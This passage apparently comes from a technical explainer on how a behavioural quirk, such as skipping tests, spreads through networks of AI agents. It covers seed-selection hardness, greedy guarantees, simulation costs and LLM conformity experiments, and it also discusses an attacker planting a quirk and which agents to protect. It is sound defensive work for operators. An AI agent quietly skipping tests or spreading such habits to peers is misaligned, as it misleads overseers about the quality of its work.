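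In the star, the orchestrator alone is a vertex cover, because it is at one end of every link. If two of the workers also read each other's reports, the orchestrator no longer covers every link, and the 10% in the first row of the star's table drops to practically zero. A pair of ordinary agents that check each other's work is therefore an effective safeguard against a habit that agents strongly resist.

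Finding out whether a network has a vertex cover of k agents is NP-hard, even on regular networks. Choosing the best seeds for a disfavoured quirk is therefore NP-hard too, and so is approximating the best choice. Suppose a fast algorithm always found seeds with at least some fixed fraction, such as a millionth, of the highest possible takeover probability. In the limit as r approaches 0, every set that is not a cover has probability zero, so the algorithm would have to return a cover whenever one of size k exists. We can quickly check whether its answer touches every link, so the algorithm would give a fast solution to the vertex cover problem. This is impossible unless P = NP, meaning that fast algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

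This result is severe, but it depends on ratios and on extreme values of r. If the best set has a takeover probability of one in ten billion and another set has a probability of zero, the ratio between them is infinite, yet an operator would treat both as harmless. For ten agents and five seeds, the proof's bounds separate covers from other sets only when r is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. On the ring, spreading the seeds out helps a disfavoured quirk at much milder values of r, but there good and bad sets differ only in degree.

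### When the advantage differs between agents

A quirk may make some agents better at spreading it and others worse. For example, a habit of sending frequent progress updates could make one agent write to its colleagues more often and leave another too busy to write. Petsinis and colleagues allow for this in the sender-first version of the model, where an acting agent replaces a neighbour's behaviour with its own, by letting each agent act at one rate when it has the quirk and at another when it does not.

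They show that choosing seeds is then at least as hard as set cover, the problem of deciding whether some k sets together contain every item on a list. An example is deciding whether some ten agents between them know every file in a project. They turn a set cover problem into a network with one agent for each set and one for each item. Their illustration has three sets and five items, which could be three dispatchers and five workers. Dispatcher A writes to workers 1 and 4, B to 1, 2 and 4, and C to 3 and 5. Every worker writes to all three dispatchers. The quirk makes dispatchers act enormously faster and workers much more slowly, and at most two seeds can be chosen.

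If B and C are the seeds, they quickly pass the quirk to all five workers. Dispatcher A still lacks it and may overwrite worker 1 or 4, but B restores the quirk almost at once. Eventually a worker passes the quirk to A, and then every agent has it.

If A and C are the seeds, no dispatcher with the quirk writes to worker 2. Worker 2 therefore keeps acting at the ordinary rate and overwrites the quirk in A and C. The workers with the quirk act too slowly to pass it to B or restore it in A and C. Once the dispatchers have lost the quirk, only these slow workers still have it, and it disappears.

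Petsinis and colleagues can push the first probability as close to 1 and the second as close to 0 as they like by making the differences in speed large enough. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether the best seeds' probability of taking over is at most 1% or more than 99%. Unlike the result for r near 0, this result also rules out estimates with a modest absolute error.

The proof requires speeds far from anything in a real deployment. The dispatchers' speed-up grows with the tenth power of the number of agents, which is about a billion for eight agents, and the workers' slowdown grows with the third power. Finding the best seeds is still NP-hard if the quirk never slows an agent down, but the proof then depends on whether the takeover probability exceeds 1 − 1/n²ⁿ. With eight agents, that threshold is less than one part in 280 trillion below certainty. Petsinis and colleagues leave open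 whether the problem is hard if the quirk gives every agent the same advantage.

They also stress that results for this version do not carry over to the copier-first voter model. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) proves that, even without bias, no agent can have a better than average chance of starting a takeover in both models.

### Choosing which agents are receptive

An operator rarely decides where a quirk starts but often decides how open each agent is to new habits, for example by instructing one agent to learn from its colleagues' reports and another to follow a fixed procedure. *Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and Karras, 2023) studies this situation with the copier-first rule. The quirk starts in a random agent. A budget of k agents can be made receptive, which means they give each neighbour that has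 the quirk a weight of 1 + δ instead of 1 when choosing whom to copy. All the others weight both behaviours equally. The task is to find the placement of receptive agents that makes a takeover most likely, which is the placement an operator would want to avoid.

This problem is NP-hard too, again because of vertex cover. In the ring of six, let each agent also count itself among its neighbours, so that it sometimes keeps what it has. If δ is very large, a receptive agent with the quirk practically never drops it, and takeover is certain once one of them has it. If every second agent is receptive, the quirk starts in a receptive agent half the time. Otherwise it starts between two receptive agents, and with probability 3/4 one of them copies it before the first agent loses it. The quirk therefore takes over with probability 87.5%. With three receptive agents in a row, the probability is only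 about 78%, because a quirk that starts among the other three may die out before it reaches a receptive agent.

On regular networks where agents count themselves, Petsinis and colleagues show that a set of receptive agents reaches the highest value possible for its size if and only if it is a vertex cover. For a weak bias, their results on rings show the opposite pattern, where receptive agents are most effective next to one another. The placement to avoid therefore depends on how strongly the receptive agents prefer the quirk, which an operator may not know in advance.

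Receptive agents can also reinforce one another. On a ring of four agents with δ = 0.1, making two opposite agents receptive raises the takeover probability from 25% to just under 26.2%. Making all four receptive raises it to over 27.4%, which is more than twice the gain. The excess is tiny, but it shows that diminishing returns, which the usual guarantee for greedy algorithms requires, do not hold in general. Diminishing returns do hold in the limit of very strong bias if every agent counts itself as a neighbour.

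The problem becomes easy if the bias is very weak and influence along each link is equal in both directions. Solving systems of linear equations then gives each agent a score, and the best receptive set consists of the k agents with the highest scores.

Petsinis and colleagues also tried several simple methods on 100 real social and community networks of 20 to 130 members. Under strong bias, a greedy algorithm and a rule that covers as many links as possible did best. Even random choices typically reached at least 95% of the best result found by any method when half the members were receptive, but they did poorly when only a tenth were.

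### Two rival habits

Choosing seeds can also be NP-hard without any preference, if two new habits compete for agents that have neither. Suppose two naming schemes for output files appear in a workspace that had none, and each agent writes the first one it picks up into its permanent instructions. Zehmakan, Zhou and Zhang (2024) analyse this process in *Viral Marketing in Social Networks with Competing Products* as a contest between a red and a blue product. In each round, every undecided member picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's colour, if it has one. Members pick neighbours as in the voter model, but they never switch colour, so the process is closer to a cascade.

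Given the members who already use blue, the task is to choose k red seeds so that as many members as possible end up red. Zehmakan and colleagues prove that fast algorithms face the same 63% limit on what they can guarantee here as in the voter model with undecided agents. Their proof starts from maximum coverage, a problem related to set cover in which the goal is to choose k sets that together contain as many items as possible. The same limit was already known for that problem.

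In their experiments, choosing seeds well made a large difference. On one network with ten randomly chosen blue members, one red seed chosen by a greedy algorithm won almost 70% of the members, and ten such seeds won over 90%. A new convention that happens to start in a well-placed agent can therefore displace a rival that started in ten others, provided most agents have not yet settled on either.

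### What hardness means in practice

All these results assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers can work well on the problems people care about. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. Either way, how well an operator can analyse a particular deployment depends on the deployment's size and structure.

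The proofs use networks designed to be difficult, whereas a deployment with one orchestrator and a few teams may have an obvious best choice of seeds. An operator of a small system also doesn't need simulation. Twelve agents have only 4,096 possible combinations of who has the quirk. For a given r, each combination has a linear equation relating its takeover probability to those of the combinations one update away. A computer can quickly solve these equations together to get the exact probability for every seed set.

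The number of combinations doubles with each additional agent, so this method becomes impractical long before a hundred agents. Durocher and colleagues note that nobody knows how hard it is to calculate the takeover probability exactly for r ≠ 1, even for a single seed set. They prove that the process ends reasonably soon if reading is mutual, so simulation gives a reliable estimate in that case. For 100 agents with four neighbours each and r = 1.1, their bound shows that a run takes at most about 3.5 million updates on average, which a computer can simulate quickly.

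The difficulty of finding the best seeds gives no protection against a quirk that starts by accident, such as when a tool error affects three agents at once. On the ring of six with r = 2, three random seeds lead to a takeover with an average probability of 83%, compared with 86% for the best three, so even an attacker who plants a quirk doesn't need the best set. If agents favour a quirk this strongly, making it less attractive to them will reduce the risk far more than guarding the three most dangerous positions.

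## Greedy seed selection and what its guarantee covers

For a favoured quirk, the greedy algorithm that Kempe and colleagues used for cascades finds seeds that are provably not much worse than the best. Given a network, a bias r and a budget of k seeds, it works as follows:

1. Start with no seeds.
2. For each agent that is not yet a seed, estimate the probability that the quirk takes over if that agent joins the current seeds.
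3. Add the agent that gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k seeds.

Suppose that only four agents in a large deployment, A to D, browse the web and could pick up a quirk there. A and B mostly influence the same colleagues. The budget is two seeds, and the numbers are invented:

| Agent | Takeover probability as the only seed | Takeover probability together with A | Gain over A alone |
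|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – | – |
| B | 35% | 48% | 8 points |
| C | 30% | 60% | 20 points |
| D | 10% | 49% | 9 points |

Greedy first picks A, the best single seed. It then picks C, which adds the most to A, and reaches 60%. The best pair, B and C, reaches 63%. Greedy misses this pair because it never removes a seed it has added.

Checking all six pairs would be easier here. But when choosing five seeds among 100 agents, greedy selection takes 490 estimates, while checking every set of five would take about 75 million.

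### Why the guarantee holds although agents can drop the quirk

Durocher and colleagues prove that when r is at least 1, the greedy seeds achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible fixation probability. This holds on any connected network, including those where one agent reads another that doesn't read it back.

The proof for cascades relied on adopters remaining adopters, so the voter model needs a different argument. It starts by describing an update in another way. Each neighbour of the updating agent gets an ordinary ticket of weight 1, and each neighbour with the quirk also gets a bonus ticket of weight r − 1. The agent draws one ticket, with probability proportional to the ticket's weight, and copies the neighbour who holds it. If one of four neighbours has the quirk and r = 1.5, that neighbour's tickets weigh 1.5 out of a total of 4.5. The agent therefore copies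 the quirk with probability 1.5/4.5, or one third, as under the original rule. Durocher and colleagues call this node duplication, because the bonus ticket acts like a second copy of the neighbour.

The ordinary tickets are the same whoever has the quirk, and a bonus ticket can only pass the quirk on. This allows a technique called coupling, which compares simulations that start from different seeds but share their random choices. Here, the second of two runs starts with all the seeds of the first and some more, and the same agent updates in both at each step. The agent draws a ticket in the second run and uses the same ticket in the first if it exists there. A ticket that exists only in the second run must be a bonus ticket, so the agent takes the quirk in that run and draws again in the first. Either way, every agent with the quirk in the first run also has it in the second, so extra seeds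 never reduce the chance of a takeover.

For diminishing returns, Durocher and colleagues couple four runs. One starts from a seed set S and one from a seed set T. A third, the combined run, starts from every seed in either set, and a fourth starts only from the seeds that S and T share. In the combined run, they also record which seed each copy of the quirk descends from. After a takeover, the agents continue to copy one another until all copies descend from a single seed, which belongs to S, to T or to both. The coupling preserves two facts throughout:

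- An agent whose copy in the combined run descends from S also has the quirk in the run that started from S, and the same is true for T.
- An agent with the quirk in the run from the shared seeds also has it in the runs from S and from T.

If the combined run ends in a takeover, then so does at least one of the runs from S and T. If the run from the shared seeds ends in a takeover, both do. Averaged over all random choices, this gives

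p(S) + p(T) ≥ p(all seeds in S or T) + p(seeds in both),

where p is the fixation probability. With S = {A, C} and T = {A, B}, the inequality means that C adds no more to A and B together than it adds to A alone. Agents may drop the quirk at any time in any of the four runs without affecting the argument.

The 63% bound follows from a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 for every objective with these two properties. The gap is the difference between the best set's probability and that of greedy's current set. Adding all k of the best seeds to greedy's set would close the gap, because extra seeds never lower the probability. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more. Greedy picks an agent that does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the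 gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e.

The same formula gives a better guarantee for small budgets, at 75% for two seeds and 67% for five. Shirzadi and colleagues report this stronger guarantee for cascades, and the same argument applies here.

An operator can also use the guarantee to calculate an upper limit on the worst-case takeover probability. If greedy finds five seeds with a takeover probability of 20%, no set of five seeds can have a probability above 20%/0.67, or about 30%. The gains from adding individual seeds often give a tighter limit. In the example, once A is a seed, the two largest gains are 20 and 9 points, so no pair can exceed 40 + 20 + 9 = 69%. The general guarantee only gives a limit of 60%/0.75 = 80%.

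### When the advantage differs between agents

The ticket argument applies to one updating agent at a time, so it also works if each agent has its own r, as long as none is below 1.

The guarantee is harder to prove for the sender-first version, because a quirk can make agents act more often, so runs with different seeds would stop matching turn for turn. In *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process*, Petsinis and colleagues give every agent the same number of turns and have the slower ones waste some of theirs. If the fastest agent acts at rate 2, an agent with rate 1 sends its behaviour to itself on half its turns. The process takes longer, but the fixation probability stays the same. They then couple four runs to prove diminishing returns, and with them the 63% guarantee, on any network where the quirk makes no agent act more slowly. This includes a network where the quirk makes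 one dispatcher act five times as often and leaves the other agents' rates unchanged.

### Estimating the takeover probability

Greedy selection needs a takeover probability for every seed set it evaluates. The usual way to estimate this is to simulate the process many times, running each simulation until all agents have the quirk or none do, and calculate the share of runs that end in a takeover.

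For mutual reading and r above 1, the limit that Durocher and colleagues prove for the length of a run is

4r/(r − 1) × Δ × n × |E|

updates on average, where Δ is the highest degree, n the number of agents and |E| the number of links. The proof uses the total degree of the agents with the quirk, which for r above 1 rises on average by at least (r − 1)/(rΔn) over any two consecutive updates and can never exceed 2|E|. The limit grows no faster than n⁴. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, note that a limit of this order holds for both the copier-first and the sender-first version. If only some of the agents favour the quirk, Petsinis and colleagues prove a limit of n⁵ for the copier-first version.

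The number of runs depends on the precision required. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, the probability that an estimate from N runs is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this has to equal 0.05, so

N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Greedy also makes many estimates, and one bad estimate can make it choose the wrong agent. Being 95% confident that all 490 estimates in the example with 100 agents are within 0.01 of their true values takes about 49,400 runs per estimate. Even then, errors of this size could reduce the guaranteed result for five seeds by up to 6.7 percentage points.

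Diminishing returns can save much of this work. An agent's gain in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now, so the greedy method can skip any agent whose earlier gain is below the best gain found so far in the current round. In the example, D added 10 points as a first seed, so once the greedy method has found that C adds 20 points to A, it need not simulate A and D together. Shirzadi and colleagues credit Leskovec and colleagues with this idea for cascades.

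*Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) gives a much faster method for cascades. The method picks a random member and traces backwards to find which members would have influenced it. After many traces, it chooses the seeds so that as many traces as possible contain at least one of them. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, while greedy with repeated simulation takes roughly n times as long. The paper leaves open whether the method extends to other models of spread.

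An estimate accurate to within 0.01 is of little use if the takeover probability is far smaller than that. This is rarely a serious problem when r is at least 1, because bias then never lowers the takeover probability. With 100 agents that have four neighbours each, a lone seed has at least a 1% chance of takeover, and about 38,000 runs are enough to estimate a 1% chance to within a tenth of its value.

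Below r = 1, the probability of takeover can shrink very quickly. On a ring of 100 agents with r = 0.9, Brewster and colleagues' exact formula gives a lone seed a chance of about three in a million. Most likely, none of 18,400 runs would end in takeover, and estimating the probability to within 10% of its value would take about 120 million runs. Estimating the probability that the quirk dies out and subtracting it from one doesn't help because, as Brewster and colleagues point out, a small relative error in a number close to 1 can be far larger than the small number that remains. An operator who only wants to know whether the risk is negligible needs fewer runs. If 18,400 runs contain no takeover, the probability is below about 0.016% with 95% confidence.

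### How greedy compares with simpler rankings

Durocher and colleagues tested greedy on four networks (Wiki, Polblogs, Twitter and Elegans), with 5% of the members as seeds and several values of r from 1 upwards. They compared it with six rankings that need no simulation. The simplest were degree and temperature. Temperature is the sum of the weights of a member's links. PageRank and eigenvector centrality rate a member highly if other highly rated members link to it. Betweenness counts how often a member lies on the shortest paths between others, and closeness measures how near it is to everyone else.

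On Wiki and Polblogs, almost every ranking did about as well as greedy, although closeness was visibly worse on Polblogs. Matching greedy was harder on Twitter. On Elegans, the rankings differed widely and greedy did best. PageRank was the most consistent of the six rankings and the first to match greedy there as r changed.

Petsinis and colleagues tested the sender-first version on a Facebook friendship network of 324 people, contacts among 242 students and teachers at a French school, contacts among 327 voles, and a network of 793 political blogs. Each member's rate was 1 without the quirk and a random number between 1 and a maximum with it, and the researchers varied that maximum. Well-connected members are poor seeds when agents overwrite their neighbours, so rival methods picked the members with the smallest degree, closeness or PageRank. Another rival method chose seeds at random.

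Greedy did best overall, and its lead was largest for small budgets. On the Facebook network, where links are mutual and unweighted, PageRank also found very good seeds. On the other three networks, which have one-way links, weights or both, only greedy found very good seeds. Picking the nodes with the smallest degree fell behind once the quirk had an advantage. Each estimate came from 5,000 simulations and could be off by about two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

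Both papers present these experiments as illustrations, and neither used a network of AI agents. The experiments still suggest when simulation is worth the effort. If links are mutual and equally strong, a simple ranking may be enough. Agent deployments often have one-way reading and very unequal traffic, which makes ranking by degree or PageRank a riskier substitute for simulation.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

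If r is below 1, a bonus ticket would need a negative weight, and the proof fails. Additional seeds can then add more and more. The equations of Brewster and colleagues for rings show this for six agents with all the seeds in a row:

| Seeds | Takeover at r = 2 | Gain from the last seed | Takeover at r = 0.5 | Gain from the last seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70.9% | 30.4 | 6.3% | 3.8 |
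| 3 | 86.1% | 15.2 | 13.9% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 93.7% | 7.6 | 29.1% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 3.8 | 59.5% | 30.4 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.5 | 100% | 40.5 |

When the guarantee applies, each seed that greedy adds gains at most as much as the one before, apart from simulation error, so rising gains suggest that the guarantee does not apply. When r is near 0, the gains may give no guidance. One or two seeds on this ring have practically no chance of success, so simulation cannot distinguish between candidates and greedy picks the first two almost at random. Three seeds work only if they are every other agent on the ring, and the first two picks fit that pattern just 40% of the time.

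The proof also fails when some agents favour the quirk and others favour the ordinary behaviour, even if the average bias is above 1. In this case too, the gain from each added seed may rise, and simulations may not finish. For the sender-first version, Petsinis and colleagues prove that runs end in reasonable time on networks with mutual links if the quirk slows no agent down and the rates do not differ too widely. If the quirk does slow some agents down, the expected time can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

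The other two failures do not show up in the simulations, because greedy can be close to optimal on a model that does not match the deployment. One is an inaccurate map of the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that language-model agents take in only part of what they receive, so a map of who is connected to whom does not show who influences whom. An agent may have access to nine reports and read only the latest. An operator can check the map by planting a harmless phrase in one agent at a time in a test copy of the system. If the phrase often appears first in agents that supposedly do not read the seeded agent, or rarely reaches agents that supposedly do, the map is wrong.

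The other is assuming the wrong copying rule. In the star without bias, greedy picks the orchestrator under the copier-first rule. If the agents instead overwrite one neighbour at a time, that choice achieves only 11% of the best result. Agents may also adopt a behaviour only after several neighbours show it, and diminishing returns can then fail.

Change without any seeds is a sign that the rule is wrong, because the voter model does not allow it. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, studied language-model agents that discussed eight claims while two rival campaigns sent them messages. When they ran the same populations without any campaign, average opinion still drifted, and on some claims this drift accounted for a sizeable part of what had looked like the campaigns' effect. An operator who tests seeds therefore also needs matching runs without them.

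A second sign is that agents respond differently to the same mix of neighbours. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that personas cause such variation, and that memory makes an agent's later decisions depend on its earlier ones. Differences in r alone are harmless as long as every r is at least 1, but the voter model does not include memory.

### Which agents to protect

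A defender wants to know which agents to keep from becoming seeds, for example by cutting their access to the web. The natural measure is how much excluding an agent as a seed lowers the highest possible takeover probability. An excluded agent can still copy the quirk from others and pass it on.

In the example with four agents, suppose that B and D together have a takeover probability of 44%, and C and D together 39%. A budget of two seeds then gives:

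| Excluded as seeds | Worst remaining pair | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B and C | 63% |
| A | B and C | 63% |
| B | A and C | 60% |
| C | A and D | 49% |
| D | B and C | 63% |
| A and B | C and D | 39% |
| A and C | B and D | 44% |
| B and C | A and D | 49% |

C is the agent most worth protecting, even though A is the best single seed and the one the greedy algorithm selects first. Excluding only A doesn't help, because the worst pair doesn't include it.

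The greedy guarantee does not automatically carry over to this reversed problem, and in this example diminishing returns fail. Excluding A alone does not lower the probability and excluding B alone lowers it by 3 points, but excluding both lowers it by 24 points. A defender who greedily chooses two agents to protect would pick C and then A, which leaves the probability at 44%, whereas protecting A and B would leave it at 39%.

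A further difficulty is that finding the worst remaining seed set is itself NP-hard. When r is at least 1, greedy seed selection bounds the worst case. For two seeds, the true worst case lies between greedy's result and that result divided by 0.75, apart from simulation error. With twenty candidates and three to protect, an operator can run greedy for all 1,140 groups and compare these ranges. If the ranges for two groups overlap, greedy alone cannot establish which group is better to protect.

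## Measuring how AI agents respond to their peers

Every seed ranking so far assumes a rule for how an agent responds to its neighbours. Without bias, an agent that sees the quirk in m of its k neighbours (k here is not the budget) shows it after the next update with probability m/k. An operator can check this rule on a single agent before relying on any ranking.

### How to run the test

In the workspace, where each agent reads nine others, the test could go like this:

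1. Put nine reports in a copy of the shared folder. In m of them the writer ran only the tests for the changed file, and in the others the writer ran all tests.
2. Give the agent a routine task and check the log to see which tests it runs.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, always from a fresh start and with the reports in a new random order.
4. Do this for every m from 0 to 9 and plot the share of runs with the shortcut against m/k.
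5. Repeat the whole test for agents with other numbers of neighbours.

Unbiased copying predicts the same straight line from 0 to 1 for every k, so one report in three has the same effect as three in nine. With a bias r, the prediction becomes rx/(rx + 1 − x), where x is m/k. This curve bows above the straight line if r is above 1 and below it if r is below 1, but it still runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on k.

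The group behaves exactly as the voter model predicts as long as the agent's probability of taking the shortcut is m/k, even if the agent weighs all nine reports rather than picking one to imitate.

The voter model also ignores what the updating agent did before. If deployed agents can see their own earlier reports, the operator should run the test once with the shortcut in those reports and once without it. A gap between the two plots means the agent has inertia, as in Even-Dar and Shapira's version, where agents count themselves among their neighbours.

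With 200 runs per point, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a straight line from a strongly curved one. The point at m = 0 needs more runs. If the shortcut appears in none of 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and even a rate that low changes the long-run outcome.

Adoption probability takes less computation to measure in open-weight models. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) calculates it directly from the model's scores for its two possible one-word answers, without repeated sampling. The paper's prompt gives the number of the agent's ten peers that accept a claim and adds that the others "have not weighed in". This wording suits a habit that has no rival yet. If the other peers have the ordinary behaviour, the test has to show the agent that they do, because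 agents with neither behaviour create a different and harder seed-selection problem.

### The same share of peers can have different effects

Baumann and Starnini ran a large test of this kind for *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Each prompt contained one of four political posts (two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights) and gave the number m of the agent's k followed peers who supported it. The agent answered yes or no to whether it would share the post. Baumann and Starnini repeated each combination of post, m and k 200 times, using 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

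| Peers who shared the post | Unbiased copying predicts | Measured, lowest to highest of the four posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 4% to 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 2% to 82% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | at most 1% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 20% to 94% |

The last two rows rule out the voter model for these agents, with or without bias, because no single value of the bias r fits both rows for any of the posts. A response of 1% to two peers in ten corresponds to an r of about 0.04, while the responses to 20 peers in 100 correspond to values of r between 1 and about 63.

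The difference also appears in the threshold share of peers above which an agent is more likely than not to share. Under unbiased copying, this threshold is 50% for every agent. Baumann and Starnini found thresholds of 28% to 34% for agents with 20 peers and 8% to 12% for agents with 152. For agents with many peers, the probability of sharing fell slightly at some points as the number of sharers rose.

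### From one agent's response to a whole network

Baumann and Starnini then let 1,000 agents influence one another. They used random networks with an average of two or five neighbours per agent, and networks with a few large hubs. Randomly chosen seeds shared the post first. An agent made a new decision each time another of its neighbours shared the post, and agents never withdrew a share, so the process is a cascade rather than a voter model.

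Repeated exposure makes an agent more likely to share in such a cascade. Suppose an agent with three neighbours shares with probability 20% when one of them has shared, 50% when two have and 90% when all three have. By the time all three have shared, the agent has had three chances to share. The probability that it has declined every time is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%, so the probability that it has shared is 96%.

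Baumann and Starnini predicted the cascades by replacing the language model with random draws from its measured responses. They also predicted them without simulation, by putting the responses into an existing theory of cascades on random networks. Both methods closely reproduced the real model's cascades, including the share of seeds at which a post suddenly reaches at least half the agents. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

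On the networks with hubs, the posts needed between 6% and 15% of the agents as seeds to reach half the network. When Baumann and Starnini ignored how many neighbours each agent had and averaged the response curves over all the degrees in the network, the predicted requirement fell to 1% or less. Agents with ten or more neighbours made up 11% of these networks, but their degrees varied so much that they accounted for 94% of the average. These agents will share a post after a smaller fraction of their neighbours have done so, so the average made the other agents seem easier to persuade than they were. Weighting the average by the number of agents at each degree reduced the error but did not remove it.

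Using the response from one large group for every agent was generally worse. When every agent responded to a given share of peers sharing the post as an agent with 155 peers does, the post spread through every network from the smallest number of seeds. When every agent instead matched that agent's response to a given number of peers sharing the post, it hardly spread. An operator who has tested only the orchestrator therefore can't apply the result to the workers.

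The close match between prediction and simulation is not very surprising, because the simulated agents had no memory and saw the same prompt as in the measurement. Their measured responses therefore fully described their behaviour. The experiment shows that the measurement should include the number of neighbours, at least for this model, prompt and set of posts, but it leaves open whether agents with memories and long tasks are equally predictable.

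Measuring every degree takes many runs for a large network, because the number of combinations of m and k grows with the square of the highest degree. A small deployment needs far fewer. In the star of one orchestrator and nine workers, there are two points to measure for a worker and ten for the orchestrator, or 2,400 runs at 200 per point.

If agents remember earlier encounters, the test must measure their response separately for each state of their memory. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used such responses for four models whose agents remembered their last five interactions. These let them simulate up to 100,000 agents without querying a model, and test how the placement of agents that never change affects the outcome.

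### Agents that follow the majority

Earlier measurements on older models departed from the voter line in a different way. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent saw a list of all the other agents and the opinion each supported, then chose its own. The opinions were meaningless letters, which the researchers kept swapping at random to cancel any preference for one letter.

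For all models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = (tanh(βm) + 1)/2.

In this formula, m is the average opinion and no longer a number of peers. It ranges from −1, when all the other agents support the second opinion, to 1, when they all support the first, and is 0 when they are evenly split. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very large β it always joins the larger side.

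| Peers with the first opinion | Average opinion m | Voter line | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 65% | 77% | 97% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

Near an even split, the curve for β = 1 is exactly as steep as the voter line. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia show that this value is also the minimum for coordination. The group keeps fluctuating around an even split when β is below 1, but one opinion gains a lasting majority when β is above 1, although some agents may go on disagreeing.

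For all agents to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size N. As the last row of the table shows, an agent whose peers all agree still chooses the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). When β is half the logarithm of N, this probability is 1/(1 + N), so about one update in every N goes against the group. A larger group therefore needs a larger β to keep such updates rare. The threshold is 1.15 for ten agents, 1.7 for thirty and about 3.5 for a thousand.

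For most of the models, however, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia therefore estimated how large a group could get and still coordinate, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

Majority-following changes what seeds can achieve. Suppose that ten agents all read one another and follow the S-curve with β = 2. The chance that a quirk reaches all ten before it disappears is then:

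| Seeds | Voter model | S-curve with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 87% |

A single accidental seed is much less dangerous than under the voter model, but seven are more dangerous. Each additional seed up to the fifth adds more risk than the one before it, so the guarantee for greedy selection does not hold. Clustering may also matter on a sparser network, because an agent counts only the majority among its own neighbours. An operator therefore has to simulate whole seed sets with the measured curve instead of adding up the risks of individual agents.

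These results come from a very simple setting. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes it as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. But a shortcut in software testing is hardly arbitrary, so swapping labels to remove the model's preference would remove part of what an operator needs to measure.

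### Unanimous peers and current models

In the voter model, unanimous peers always win the agent over, whether there is one of them or ten.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) measured how unanimous peers affect six models of late 2026: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to show which words it used by itself. It then chose between words for each blank, again 100 times, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

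When the model had also used that word in the first round, one participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase was largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73 points, and smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

When a word was close in meaning to the model's favourite but the model had never used it in the first round, ten unanimous peers raised the average share of times it was chosen by 30 percentage points. When alone, the models had chosen these words no more often than the alternative, so the average share with ten peers was at most 80%. For words with a very different meaning, ten peers made practically no difference.

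Both results contradict the voter model, because adoption depended on the number of unanimous peers and usually stayed below 100%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports an even weaker effect on tasks with a right answer, where six models that could reliably solve the tasks joined a unanimous wrong group only 10.4% of the time. An agent that does not always follow unanimous peers can drop a quirk that everyone else has, so a complete takeover may not last.

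Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's measurements give only the starting point of each response curve, taken from the choices the model made alone, and its right-hand end. Because they did not test divided groups, their data cannot show whether the curve between those points is straight or S-shaped.

Some agents' responses may barely change as the share of peers grows. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a stated norm between 80% and 88% of the time, and a casual mention by a few people worked about as well as an order from an executive. The experiment varied the authority behind the norm, not the share of peers. If agents are similarly insensitive to the number of peers, one report with the shortcut could have nearly the same effect as nine. The operator would then mainly need to know how many agents can see that one report.

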